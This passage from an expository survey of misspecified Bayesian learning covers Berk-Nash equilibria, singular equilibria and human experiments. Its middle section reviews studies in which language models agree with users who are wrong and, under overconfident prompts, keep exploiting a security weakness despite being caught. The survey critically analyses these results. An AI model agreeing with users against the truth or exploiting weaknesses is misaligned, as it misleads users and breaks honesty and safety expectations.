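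A patient agent thinks that one of two arms pays 1 and that a few trials will show which. At even odds, it expects only 0.5 from the next trial, less than the sure payoff of 0.6. But it expects that the arm that looks better after one trial would earn it 0.69 on average, and after two trials 0.76. If its discount factor is 0.5 or more, it never takes the sure payoff and keeps switching between the two arms, earning an average of 0.35. Both of its models wrongly predict that one arm pays 1, and the more it values future payoffs, the more it will give up now to find that arm.

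Patience does not change the possible resting points if all the best-fitting models make the same predictions about the actions the agent takes. Esponda and Pouzo show that further results then leave the agent's beliefs unchanged, so it has nothing to gain from experimenting with those actions. The example does not meet this condition, because X and Y fit equally well overall but disagree about every result. The next payoff therefore always seems likely to show which is right.

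### Bounding behaviour without proving that it converges

Convergence can be hard to prove when there are many actions or models. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) show how one can rule out actions in the long run without working out the agent's path. They call a set of actions self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. The largest such set contains every action that the agent takes infinitely often.

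To find it, we start with all actions and repeatedly remove those that no such belief supports. For example, the seller with true demand of $15-2p$ is certain that the slope is 1 but considers every intercept possible. If its average price so far is $\bar p$, the best-fitting intercept is $15-\bar p$ and it charges $(15-\bar p)/2$. Prices between $0 and $7.50 can lead only to prices between $3.75 and $7.50, which can lead only to prices between $3.75 and $5.63, and then between $4.69 and $5.63. The range halves at each step and shrinks to $5, so the seller's price converges to $5 with probability one.

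The method is less informative about Nyarko's monopolist. Charging either price leads the monopolist to beliefs under which the other is optimal, so the method can't eliminate either price, and it doesn't show how often the monopolist charges each. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes the same pattern for a choice between honest and sycophantic behaviour, where in some cases neither is an equilibrium but both are rationalizable.

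### Explanations that fit equally well

Berk's theorem does not determine what an agent believes when many models fit its data equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that Bayes' rule often still selects among them if the agent considers a continuum of models.

In Jin's main example, a worker receives two measures of her performance, both of which average zero. She believes the first averages $q(c-d)$ and the second $q(q-c)$, where $q$ is her ability, $c$ describes her circumstances, and $d$ is a threshold she knows. All three lie between 0 and 1. Her beliefs fit the averages perfectly if she thinks either that she has no ability, whatever her circumstances, or that her ability and circumstances both equal $d$.

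After $t$ observations, models with a divergence of up to about $1/t$ remain plausible. Around the no-ability explanation, they form a strip whose width, and therefore area, is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. Around the other explanation, they form a disc whose radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, so its area is proportional to $1/t$. With a smooth prior, posterior probability is roughly proportional to area. The odds in favour of no ability therefore grow in proportion to $\sqrt t$, although neither explanation ever predicts better than the other. For example, the odds are about ten times higher after 10,000 observations than after 100.

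Jin calls the exponent at which this area shrinks the *local learning coefficient*. It is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc, and the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting models with the smallest coefficient. The coefficient is larger for explanations that need more coincidences, and smaller if the coincidences only need to hold approximately. If the worker's output depended on the cubes of $c-d$ and $q-c$, small differences would barely affect it. The coefficient of the second explanation would fall to 1/3, and she would come to believe it even though it requires two coincidences.

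A *singular equilibrium* is an action that is optimal under some belief confined to the models with the smallest coefficient. Jin proved that any action an agent settles on must be a singular equilibrium, which rules out some Berk–Nash equilibria. Suppose the worker's threshold is 0.8, her payoff is the sum of the two measures, and she could move to a job with a threshold of 0.4 at a cost of 0.1 per period. Before that cost, the new job would actually also pay her zero on average. If she moves, she can explain her results by an ability and circumstances of exactly 0.4. She would then expect −0.16 from the old job and −0.10 from the new one, so staying in the new job is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But the longer she stays there, the more her results support the belief that she has no ability. Under that belief, the old job pays zero and the new one loses her 0.1 per period, so only staying in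 the old job is a singular equilibrium.

Some problems have no singular equilibrium, and Jin found that this can happen even when the true model is in the class. Suppose the threshold in the first job is 0.5 and the worker's ability and circumstances are both actually 0.5. She believes that ability is a handicap in the second job, where the two measures average $2(0.5-q)$ and $c-0.5$, and moving there costs 0.2 per period. In the first job she gradually comes to believe that she has no ability, which makes the second job look better. In the second job she learns the true values from her results, and under those values the first job is better, so she can't settle on either.

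The cycle appears to slow greatly. Each period in the second job reduces the odds of the no-ability explanation by a factor of about 1.6 on average, while time in the first job raises them only in proportion to $\sqrt t$. Multiplying the number of periods by 100 therefore adds only about five periods in the second job.

This cycle is consistent with Easley and Kiefer's theorem, which allows beliefs not to converge for a set of true models with zero prior probability. The worker's true ability and circumstances are a single point in a square, and her smooth prior gives every point zero probability. If she gave that point positive probability, its weight would not shrink with the disc around it, and she would eventually become certain of the truth and stay in the first job.

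## Experiments with people and with language models

The results so far describe agents that apply Bayes' rule exactly and never question their model class. Real learners may not apply the rule exactly, and they may question their model class, so experimenters have tested the predictions on people and on language models.

### Overconfident people guessing a number

In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) tested the theory of Heidhues and colleagues on 171 men at the University of Bonn, mostly students. Each took an intelligence test and, a week later, estimated his rank. Seventy-nine men overrated their rank, by 29 percentiles on average, another 79 underrated it, and 13 estimated it correctly.

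In each of six rounds, participants then made four guesses at a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After a guess $e$ they saw a score, which apart from a little noise was

$$20+0.8\,\big(28.6A+\Phi-0.48\,|e-\Phi|\big)$$

where $A$ is the participant's true rank as a fraction and $\Phi$ is the hidden number. A low score could therefore mean a low rank, a low number or a bad guess. Participants had tables that showed which numbers and ranks fitted each score, so they didn't need to do the arithmetic.

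Suppose the number is 0 and a participant overrates his rank by 10 percentiles. His first guess, 0, is right, but his score is lower than he expects. If he never doubts his rank, he concludes that the number is about −2 and guesses that. This wrong guess lowers his score further, which he takes as evidence of an even lower number. His next two guesses are −3 and −4.

In half the rounds, the experimenters broke this loop by basing the score after the second and third guesses only on the first guess, and participants knew this.

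| Average change since the first guess | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, score follows each guess | −3.68 | −4.25 | −4.52 |
| Overconfident, score fixed by first guess | −3.35 | −2.96 | −2.99 |
| Underconfident, score follows each guess | +2.79 | +1.33 | +1.27 |
| Underconfident, score fixed by first guess | +3.49 | +3.08 | +3.20 |

Overconfident participants moved further from the number only when their own guesses affected the score. Between the second and fourth guesses, they moved down 1.19 more with the loop than in the control rounds, about two thirds of what the theory predicts. Underconfident participants guessed too high at first, then corrected about half of the error, which also fits the theory. However, about four fifths of the overconfident participants' final error was already there after they misread the first score, before the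 loop could have any effect.

The overconfident participants' errors were about 40% smaller than predicted, largely because they didn't treat their rank as fixed. By the end, their average overestimate had fallen from 29 to 17 percentiles, and 18% of them judged their rank correctly. Another 155 men did the same task with a score based on a stranger's test result. Those who overrated the stranger finished about 1.1 closer to the number than those who overrated themselves, partly because they were more willing to lower their opinion of the stranger. The theory assumes that the agent is certain of its ability, but these participants were only reluctant to revise a flattering belief, and that was enough to produce a smaller error of the same kind.

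Not all the evidence supports the loop. In another experiment, participants took tests that were marked incorrectly and had to learn how accurate the marker was. Overconfident participants were again too pessimistic about the unknown quantity, in this case the marker's accuracy, but the experimenters found no evidence that the way participants learned was the cause.

*Misguided Effort* (2025) used a simulated labour market to test whether a mistaken belief leads to a bad decision about something else, which guessing a number doesn't show. Earnings depended either on chance or on relative performance (Drobner, 2025, *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*). Participants saw what they had earned, judged how much effort pays, and then chose how hard to work. Both overconfident and underconfident people misjudged the returns to effort and chose worse effort levels as a result.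 *The Dark Side of Overconfidence* (Drobner and Orhun, 2023), which appears to be the plan for this study, set a target of 2,000 participants in the United States.

Choosing one's own data could also help overconfident people. Drobner and Orhun (*Misguided Inference and Asymmetric Correction*, August 2026) registered an experiment in which participants can switch environments. The researchers expect overconfident participants to choose environments where they think ability matters more, and so to receive more evidence that corrects their overconfidence.

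### Errors that survive 200 rounds of feedback

People can keep a wrong belief even when the evidence doesn't depend on what they do. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, asked 128 students in California to judge whether a project was a success after seeing a test result. Of every 100 projects, 15 were successes, and the test was right 80% of the time. A positive result therefore meant a success with probability

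$$\frac{0.15\times0.8}{0.15\times0.8+0.85\times0.2}\approx0.41$$

Half the students knew these figures, and the other half could learn only from the results. In each of 200 rounds, everyone saw a test result and the true outcome, with a record of all earlier rounds on the screen. In the first round, 56% of the students who knew the figures put the chance of success at 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, which ignores how rare successes are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

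| Average belief after a positive result, round 200 (correct answer: 41%) | Knew the figures | Didn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Round-by-round results | 54% | 46% |
| Results, plus a message after round one that the first answer was wrong | 43% | not tested |
| Results added up into frequencies | 44% | 41% |

The students with the figures knew more but finished further from the truth than the students without them. Those in the first group whose initial answer was not 80% and 20% did about as well as the students without the figures, so the gap came from that particular mistake. In both the first and last rounds, 13% of the students with the figures answered exactly 80% and 20%.

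The students had plenty of evidence against a rate of 80%. In 200 rounds a student saw about 59 positive results, of which about 24 were successes, whereas a rate of 80% predicts 47. For a Bayesian who considered both 41% and 80% possible, those results would shift the odds by a factor of about a billion in favour of 41%. But the students could consider other answers, since a single message that they were wrong moved them most of the way to the correct rate.

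Many students didn't use the evidence. Esponda and colleagues ran a version in which students could lock in their answers and stop seeing results. Of the students given the figures, only half chose to see more than 20 rounds, and 4% saw all 200. Of those not given the figures, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200. The students' beliefs didn't affect the projects' outcomes, but they did affect how many outcomes the students looked at, so the students partly chose the data they learned from.

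A simple learning model fitted to the results separates students' confidence in their first answer from their inattention to later results. For a positive result, students with the figures gave their first answer the weight of 4.2 observations, compared with 2.2 for students without them. They also learned as if they had taken in only 10% of the later results, compared with 18% for the other group. By round 200, this lower attention explained a large part of the remaining gap.

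The same thing happened in a voting problem with 130 people per condition. One option looked safe and the other risky, but the risky-looking option could never pay less. After 99 rounds, 57% of those who knew the payoffs chose it, compared with 75% of those who didn't. When the experimenters described the options in a more complicated way, people who knew the payoffs were less confident at the start and chose correctly 70% of the time. People can learn more easily from a difficult problem than from one that seems obvious, because they keep watching the results.

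### A theory of why language models agree with users

*Epistemic Traps* applies the theory of misspecified learning to language models. Its main example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. An agent can either agree with the user or be honest and correct them, and the user then approves or doesn't. The true approval rates are $p_S$ for agreeing and $p_H$ for honesty. The agent is certain that the two rates add up to one, so it has a single unknown, $\theta$, and expects approval at a rate of $\theta$ if it agrees and $1-\theta$ if it is honest.

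We can treat this as a coin. An approved agreement and a rejected correction each have probability $\theta$ in the agent's model, so both count as successes. The other two outcomes count as failures. The best-fitting rate is the actual frequency of successes, which for an agent that agrees in a share $s$ of rounds is

$$\theta^*=s\,p_S+(1-s)(1-p_H)$$

The agent prefers agreeing if $\theta^*$ is above one half and honesty if it is below.

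Suppose honesty has an approval rate of 0.8 and agreeing 0.6. Then $\theta^*=0.2+0.4s$, where $s$ is the share of past actions in which the agent agreed. This exceeds one half when $s$ is above 75%, so the agent keeps agreeing above that share and becomes honest below it. If it only ever agrees, it correctly predicts an approval rate of 0.6 for agreeing but expects 0.4 for honesty, half the true rate. Being honest in every fifth round doesn't correct this, because $\theta^*$ is then 0.52 and the agent still prefers to agree. An agent with separate estimates for the two actions would learn from the same trials that honesty gets more approval.

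The two rates can each be above or below one half, which gives four regions:

| Approval for honesty | Approval for agreeing | What the theory predicts | With the correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | honesty | honesty |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | agreeing | agreeing |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | either can persist | honesty |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | switching, with agreeing in 25% of rounds | honesty |

These are the lock-in and switching regimes from the previous section. *Epistemic Traps* concludes that rewarding honesty more than agreement isn't enough. Honesty is the only behavior that can persist if its approval rate is above one half and the approval rate for agreeing is below one half.

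The boundary at one half comes from the assumption that the rates add up to one. If the agent instead believed that they add up to 1.4, as they do in the third row, its boundary would be at 0.7. Agreeing would no longer be stable at 0.6, but honesty would be. The theory therefore predicts these regions only if models believe that the rates add up to one.

### Six language models in a feedback game

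To test the prediction, the experimenters had language models respond to users who were always wrong, for example by claiming that the earth is flat. They told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to look at the history to see what earned it. The model could only choose between "agree" and "correct". It played 50 rounds and could see the last ten, including its choices and scores. The experimenters tried 100 combinations of approval rates and ran each one ten times.

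The models were Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Newer models have superseded all six, and the last three were small or fast versions even when they were current.

The broad pattern matched the theory in all six models. In the last ten rounds, the models almost never agreed with the user when only honesty had a high approval rate, and almost always agreed when only agreeing did. When both rates were high, runs with the same rates often ended differently, and some models stayed with agreeing even though honesty also worked well. Switching was most common when both rates were low. *Epistemic Traps* shows the match with the theory in heatmaps and box plots but gives no statistic for how closely the observed boundaries follow the predicted ones.

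### Whether too little exploration explains the same choices

The experimenters neither put the belief that the rates add up to one into the prompt nor measured whether the model held it. They argue that training on human preferences leaves models with a tendency to confuse satisfaction with agreement. That would explain why a model starts out expecting agreement to do well. It wouldn't explain why the model should assume that any increase in the approval rate for agreeing lowers the rate for honesty by the same amount, which is the assumption that produces the four regions.

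A much simpler agent produces the same regions. It knows that the two rates are separate, considers every rate equally likely at first, remembers only ten rounds and never experiments. If it agreed in all ten, it compares its estimate for agreeing with one half, which is its estimate for honesty when it remembers no honest rounds. An agent that thinks the rates add up to one makes the same comparison, because honesty looks better to it exactly when its estimate for agreeing falls below one half. The two agents behave identically as long as all the rounds they remember contain the same action. When both rates are low, the simpler agent also keeps switching, because it forgets how badly the other action did.

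*Epistemic Traps* compares its predictions with those for an agent that already knows both rates. The results are evidence that the language models don't behave like that agent, but they don't show whether the cause is a wrong world model or too little exploration and a short memory. A language model might also repeat its earlier choices because it treats them as evidence, as the self-deluded imitators did.

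Experimenters could use mixed histories to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a model has agreed eight times and received six approvals, and has been honest twice and received two. An agent that assumes the two approval rates add up to one counts six of the ten outcomes in favor of agreeing, so it agrees. An agent that estimates the rates separately puts them at 0.70 for agreeing and 0.75 for honesty, so it chooses honesty. Experimenters could also ask the model how much approval it expects from the action it isn't taking.

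The runs in which both approval rates were high suggest that these models explored too little to correct an early belief. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, a model that is always honest earns 40 approvals in 50 rounds on average, and one that always agrees earns 30. But the ten-round record made exploration less useful than usual. Even if a model had split the visible rounds equally, the record would show more approvals for honesty only 64% of the time, and more for agreeing 14% of the time. A model with the full record could learn much more from the same trials, so if it still explored too little, that would be stronger evidence of a problem in the model itself.

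### Beliefs written into the prompt

In a second experiment, the experimenters did impose the beliefs. Each model chose between reporting a security weakness, which always earned 10 points, and exploiting it, which earned 100 points if the model wasn't caught and lost 100 if it was. If the chance of getting caught is $p$, exploiting earns $100-200p$ points on average, so it is the better choice only if $p$ is below 0.45.

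The prompts gave the models three views of this risk. They told an "overconfident" model to estimate it at less than 10% and rarely change its mind, even after failures. They told a "pessimistic" model to estimate it at more than 90% and treat safety as its highest priority. A "conflicted" model was told to use the frequency it had observed, but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. The experimenters varied the true risk from 0% to 100% and again showed the models the last ten of 50 rounds.

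When prompted to be overconfident, all six models kept exploiting the weakness almost every time, even when they always got caught. They lost 100 points a round, although their instructions implied an expected gain of at least 80. When prompted to be pessimistic, the models almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. *Epistemic Traps* takes this to confirm that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe. But the prompts told the models what to believe and, in the overconfident case, to disregard evidence against it, so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. The pessimistic prompt also told the models to put safety first, which could have produced the same behaviour without any belief about risk.

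The conflicted models had more room to learn. They exploited the weakness less often as the risk rose, but many didn't stop completely even when the risk was well above 45%. In the theory, this happens because they hold optimistic beliefs that the data have not ruled out. Another possible explanation is that the models see a record of only the last ten rounds. After ten reports in a row, a model can no longer see any round in which it got caught, so it has no observed frequency of getting caught to use. If it then tries again, gets caught and goes back to reporting each time, it will exploit the weakness about once every eleven rounds for as long as the game lasts.

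### What the tests imply about deployed models

*Epistemic Traps* makes a much larger claim, that sycophancy, hallucination and deception in deployed models are stable results of wrong world models. The evidence doesn't establish this for any of the three. For hallucination, the theory reuses the sycophancy equations, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and honesty with a less polished truth. But the feedback game only tested whether models agree with users.

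Sycophancy may not require a wrong world model. The paper notes that the people who rate answers often prefer agreement. If they approve of agreement more often than honesty, a language model that has learned both approval rates correctly will also agree, because agreeing earns more approval. The wrong-model explanation differs from this one only where honesty earns more approval and the model still agrees. To apply it to a deployed model, researchers would first have to show that honest answers earned more approval during its training.

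They would also have to show that training works like the game. In the game, the models learned about two labelled actions from ten visible rounds, while their weights stayed fixed. Training changes the weights using feedback on a wide variety of answers, and a model can learn from a correction in one conversation how to respond in another. This gives the model evidence about honesty even on questions where it has always agreed. The agent in the theory gets that evidence only by being honest itself.

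## How a self-consistent error can be noticed and corrected

Most of the theory so far assumes that agents never suspect their own models. Esponda and Pouzo point out that many agents know their models are approximations, and that economists have only recently begun to study how such agents revise them. An agent whose best available model still fits badly has evidence of the error in its own records. But if its beliefs match its data exactly, no check on its current behaviour can expose the error, so it has to act differently and consider models outside its class.

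### Errors already visible in the records

The agent that tosses a red and a blue coin equally often is certain that they share one success rate, so it settles on 0.6 when the true rates are 0.8 and 0.4. It could find its mistake with a *posterior predictive check*, which means simulating new tosses from its fitted model and checking whether some feature of the real data is unusual among the simulations. After 24 tosses of each coin, the simulated difference between the two success frequencies has a standard deviation of 0.14 around zero. The real difference is about 0.4, and only about one simulation in 200 would produce a difference that large.

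The overall success frequency matches the agent's model, so the agent can detect the error only by comparing the colours, and its model gives it no reason to do so.

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) use this mechanism in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* to explain why people can overlook evidence that their own theory makes very unlikely. In their framework, people neglect information that is irrelevant under their mistaken theory, so they discover the error only if the data they consider relevant also contradict the theory. An agent paid the same for both coins can ignore colour forever, but if it has to report each coin's results to a different owner, it may come across the two rates by accident. Requiring the agent to record everything before it decides what matters would help, though storing and examining the extra data takes more memory and time.

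A failed check doesn't show that the error matters. If the true rates were 0.60 and 0.61, about 19,000 tosses of each coin would typically reveal the difference, but choosing the wrong coin would cost only a cent per toss. This may be one reason researchers often skip such tests. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) reviewed recent articles in the *American Economic Review* that fit models by matching several features of the data at once. When there are more features than unknowns, a poor match can show that the model is wrong, but the review found little formal testing for this.

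### Errors that only a new action can reveal

The overconfident worker, who is certain that her ability is 2 when it is 1, passes every such check at her usual effort of 0.618. She has to try a different level of effort to expose the error.

| Effort tried | Output she predicts | Actual average output | Trials until the gap is two standard errors | Change in payoff she expects | Actual change in payoff |
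|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.854 | 2.000 | 188 | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| 1.382 | 2.090 | 2.382 | 47 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1.618 | 2.236 | 2.618 | 27 | −0.50 | −0.12 |
| 2.618 | 2.854 | 3.618 | 7 | −2.00 | −1.24 |

The changes in payoff are per trial, compared with her usual effort. With larger changes in effort, she detects the error sooner but loses more payoff per trial. At an effort of 1.618, she loses about 3.2 in total over the 27 trials. At 1.382 she needs more trials but loses nothing, because that effort is as far above the best level as her usual effort is below it. With these numbers of trials, she has only an even chance of seeing a gap of at least two standard errors. She needs four times as many for a 98% chance.

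She also has to compare predictions and results separately for each level of effort. If she has already worked 10,000 periods at 0.618 and pools all the results, the 27 trials add about 10 units of unexplained output to a total whose noise has a standard deviation of 100.

The trials don't correct her if she only updates within her old model class. If she kept her effort at 1.618 long enough for her belief to settle, her estimate of the return would rise from 0.618 to 0.724. Once she could choose her effort again, the estimate would fall back to 0.618. If she adds the 27 trials to her 10,000 earlier periods, her estimate rises by only about 0.0005.

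She would see little reason to run the trials even if she had some doubt about her model. Suppose she thought there was a 5% probability that her ability and the return were both 1. Even if 27 trials were certain to settle the question, they would look worthwhile to her only if she could use the answer for about 3,600 periods. The variation in her effort may therefore have to come from outside, for example from an employer who sets it or a schedule of forced trials.

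### Trials chosen by the wrong model

An agent that experiments may choose its trials by how much it expects to learn from them. If its model is wrong, these trials can make its predictions worse.

Suppose the average outcome at setting $x$ is $x^2$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1, but the agent believes the relationship is a straight line. The most informative way to estimate a line is to run half the trials at 0 and half at 1. The agent then settles on $y=x$, which fits both settings perfectly but predicts 0.5 at the midpoint, where the true average is 0.25. The line's mean squared error over the whole range is 1/30. If the agent spread its trials evenly, it would settle on $y=x-1/6$, with a mean squared error of 1/180. Choosing the most informative trials therefore makes the long-run error six times as large. The agent also can't detect the error from those trials, because a line can fit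 the averages at any two settings exactly.

With little data, the informative design can still be better because it reduces the effect of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, trials at the two ends give more accurate predictions on average for up to 24 trials, and evenly spread trials are better for larger numbers of trials.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) analyses this problem for experiments designed by Bayesian methods. It divides prediction error into misspecification bias, estimation bias and a third term, "error (de-)amplification", which depends on the choice of trials. It proposes choosing trials that are informative, represent the conditions in which the agent will use the model, and dampen the error. This rule did better than the traditional one in the paper's tests with wrong models. The designer needs some idea of where the predictions will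 matter to apply it.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

A reviewer of the statistical literature, Armstrong (2025), notes that much of it deals with misspecification by expanding the model until researchers can defend it as correct. For the worker, this would mean treating her ability $\alpha$ as unknown. Her average outputs at the two levels of effort then give two equations:

$$(\alpha+0.618)\,\theta=1.618\qquad(\alpha+1.618)\,\theta=2.618$$

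Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a return of 1, so her ability is also 1. After 27 trials, her estimate of the return has a standard error of about 0.19. But if she never varies her effort, she has only the first equation, and many combinations of ability and return satisfy it, including the mistaken one she started with. She therefore needs both the wider class and the new action to correct her mistake.

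*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that uses one model at a time but can switch to a rival. The agent tracks the *Bayes factor*, the probability of all its data under the rival divided by their probability under its current model. Each probability is an average over the model's parameter values, weighted by the prior. The agent switches when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ greater than 1. Statisticians often treat a factor of 20 as strong evidence.

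In Ba's main example, an artist with talent 1 chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales equal demand times the sum of his effort and talent. Demand is 2, and his best effort is 1. An artist who is certain that his talent is 0 attributes his sales to high demand. At an effort of 1, he infers a demand of 4, so an effort of 2 seems best. At an effort of 2, he infers a demand of 3, so an effort of 1 seems best. No single level of demand explains his sales at both efforts, so if his rival model includes the truth, he eventually switches to it, however high his threshold for switching.

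Suppose an artist's sales equal his effort plus his talent, multiplied by demand. His talent is 1 and demand is 2, but he is certain that his talent is 2. He can settle on an effort of 0 and the belief that demand is 1. He then expects sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, which matches the actual sales of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. More data at this effort don't favour the true model over his, so he may never switch to it.

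Ba concludes that overconfidence is more likely to survive than underconfidence. In this example, the difference depends on the artist having only three levels of effort. If the underconfident artist could choose any level, he could settle on an effort of about 1.44 and a demand of about 3.39, where his predictions would also match his sales exactly.

More generally, Ba proved that a model can survive against every possible rival, given a suitable prior, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which an agent using only that model can get stuck. The threshold $\alpha$ doesn't affect which models can survive, but it does affect the prior they need. If a model has no dead ends of certain kinds, its prior must give the beliefs that support such equilibria a total probability of at least $1/\alpha$, which is 5% for a threshold of 20.

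This requirement can favour a simple wrong model over a complicated correct one. A correct model that spreads its prior over 50 parameter values may give the true value a probability of only 2%. In Ba's example of people who choose news sources without fully recognising the sources' bias, a crude two-sided view of politics can replace the correct, more complex view.

An agent also can't simply consider every rival model. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, Ba found that with an unlimited number of rivals even the true model may not last, because some rival will happen to fit the noise better. The agent in Ba's framework also never experiments to find out which model is right. If the worker's rival model had an ability and return of 1, about 41 trials at an effort of 1.618 would typically push the Bayes factor past 20, but at an effort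 of 0.618 the two models make the same predictions.

### Selection by results

A population may drop a wrong model even if none of its members changes their mind, because members with better models do better. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to higher payoffs spread. Occasionally a few people adopt a wider model class. If the existing beliefs match the data exactly, the wider class can't fit any better, so the population's behaviour persists. Selection therefore doesn't remove self-confirming errors in this framework.

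If the existing model fits badly, the newcomers will find one that fits better, but they may earn less as a result. In the earlier example with arms that pay 0.6 and 1.2, the model that fits better on both arms leads agents to choose the worse arm. Suppose everyone starts with the other model and takes the better arm. A few newcomers who consider both models adopt the better-fitting one, switch to the worse arm and earn half as much as everyone else. The original model survives despite its worse fit because it leads to the better action. A single agent using Ba's rule with a threshold of 20 would typically abandon the original model after about four periods.

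Newcomers can also help others without doing better themselves. If they try an action that others avoid, people with the old model may see the results and act differently. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that errors last longer in closed groups whose members have similar preferences, because they produce data about fewer actions. If workers of equal ability disliked effort to different degrees, they would choose different levels of effort, and a newcomer who treated ability as unknown could solve for both unknowns from their combined records.

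When agents compete with one another, a wrong model can displace a correct one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) analyses games in which players know which kind of opponent they face. Suppose two firms with no costs sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both understand the market, each produces 4 and earns 16. Suppose instead that a few firms are certain that each unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does, and estimate the rest of the demand curve from their data. When one of these firms faces a firm that understands the market, the mistaken firm produces 6 and the other cuts its output to 3. The mistaken firm then earns 18 while the other earns 9, and its price prediction is exactly right.

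Because the mistaken firms earn more, they spread. Once nearly all firms are mistaken, each earns only 11.52, but a firm that understands the market would earn even less against them, 10.24. Selection has left every firm worse off and removed the correct model. This can't happen to a single agent facing a fixed process, because the best action under the true model then earns at least as much as any other.

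He and Libgober also find cases in which agents with a wrong model do badly when they are rare but well when they are common. They then learn from their encounters with one another, which can lead them to more profitable beliefs.

### Giving each observation less weight

*Tempered* updating slows down learning by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mu_{t+1}(\theta)\propto q_\theta(y_t\mid a_t)^{\eta}\,\mu_t(\theta)$$

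Each observation then changes the log-odds by only a fraction $\eta$ of the usual amount. In the earlier example of a fair coin with candidate rates of 0.6 and 0.3, setting $\eta=0.5$ reduces the average odds after 100 tosses from about 800 to 1 to about 28 to 1.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 why tempering can be useful. They studied Bayesian regression with a class of models that contained the right curve but wrongly assumed that all observations were equally noisy. The ordinary posterior preferred needlessly complicated curves that predicted badly. Tempering largely solved the problem in their simulations, and they proposed choosing $\eta$ by testing how well the posterior predicts each new observation. Massari and Newton offer a different defence, showing that evolutionary competition between updating rules can favour a generalised form of Bayes' rule.

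Tempering with a fixed $\eta$ doesn't change which models fit best for any given behaviour, because it scales every model's divergence by the same factor. The overconfident worker would still settle on 0.618, but more slowly.

Tempering can, however, change which of two stable errors an agent ends up with. In the earlier lock-in example, where two arms yield 0.6 and 0.8, a Thompson sampling agent that starts from even odds has a 23% chance of settling on the worse arm. With $\eta=0.1$, that chance drops to about 6%, because early luck matters less. But if the agent starts out 80% sure of the model recommending the worse arm, tempering raises the chance from 37% to 58%, because the starting belief matters more.

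### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

An agent can also keep its incorrect models but choose actions that would do less harm if those models were wrong. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can bet a dollar on heads, bet a dollar on tails or stay out. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%. The 40% model fits better, so the agent bets on tails. It expects to win an average of 20 cents per bet but actually loses an average of 20 cents.

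Lanzani's agent is more cautious. It chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,\min_p\Big(E_p[u(a,y)]+\frac1\lambda\,KL\big(p\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)\Big)$$

where $u(a,y)$ is the payoff. For each model, the agent considers less favourable outcome probabilities $p$, with a penalty for straying further from the model. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the penalty and makes the agent more cautious. The agent sets $\lambda$ by dividing its models' average shortfall in log-likelihood, compared with the best fit in a much wider class, by a constant $c$. It therefore becomes more cautious when its models explain the data poorly.

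In the coin example, the shortfall approaches 0.081 nats per toss, and not betting looks better once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.405. An agent that sees every toss, whether or not it bets, eventually stops betting if $c$ is below 0.2.

Lanzani proved that a suitable $c$ achieves two goals if the same model fits best whatever the agent does and a continuity condition holds. The agent earns at least nearly what it could guarantee itself, and it does nearly as well as possible if its models are nearly right. Rules that are always much more lenient or much more demanding fail at one of these goals in some problems. However, the right $c$ depends on the problem.

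This caution doesn't help the overconfident worker. Her model fits her data perfectly, so $\lambda$ shrinks to zero and she behaves as before. When the fit is imperfect, caution can reduce or increase an existing bias. People who think tax is a fixed proportion of income work too much, and caution makes them work less because they are unsure what they will keep. Lanzani cites evidence that about 40% of people hold such beliefs but fewer act on them. In contrast, a buyer who overlooks adverse selection already bids too low, and caution lowers the bid further because a bid of zero carries no risk.

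Caution can also prevent behaviour from settling. Suppose the betting agent sees the coin only when it bets, and $c$ is 0.1. While it isn't betting, it gets no evidence against its models, so their average shortfall declines and it starts betting again. It then does worse than its models predict, and it stops. In the long run it bets in half of all periods and loses an average of 10 cents per period.

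Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank doesn't realise that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable as well as higher. Under a conservative policy its models fit well, so it gains confidence and becomes aggressive. Inflation then varies more than its models allow, and the bank becomes cautious again. Lanzani argues that the bank has little incentive to break the cycle because it is nearly indifferent between the two policies. But that indifference depends on its wrong models. The betting agent is also nearly indifferent, yet it would save 10 cents per period by never betting again.
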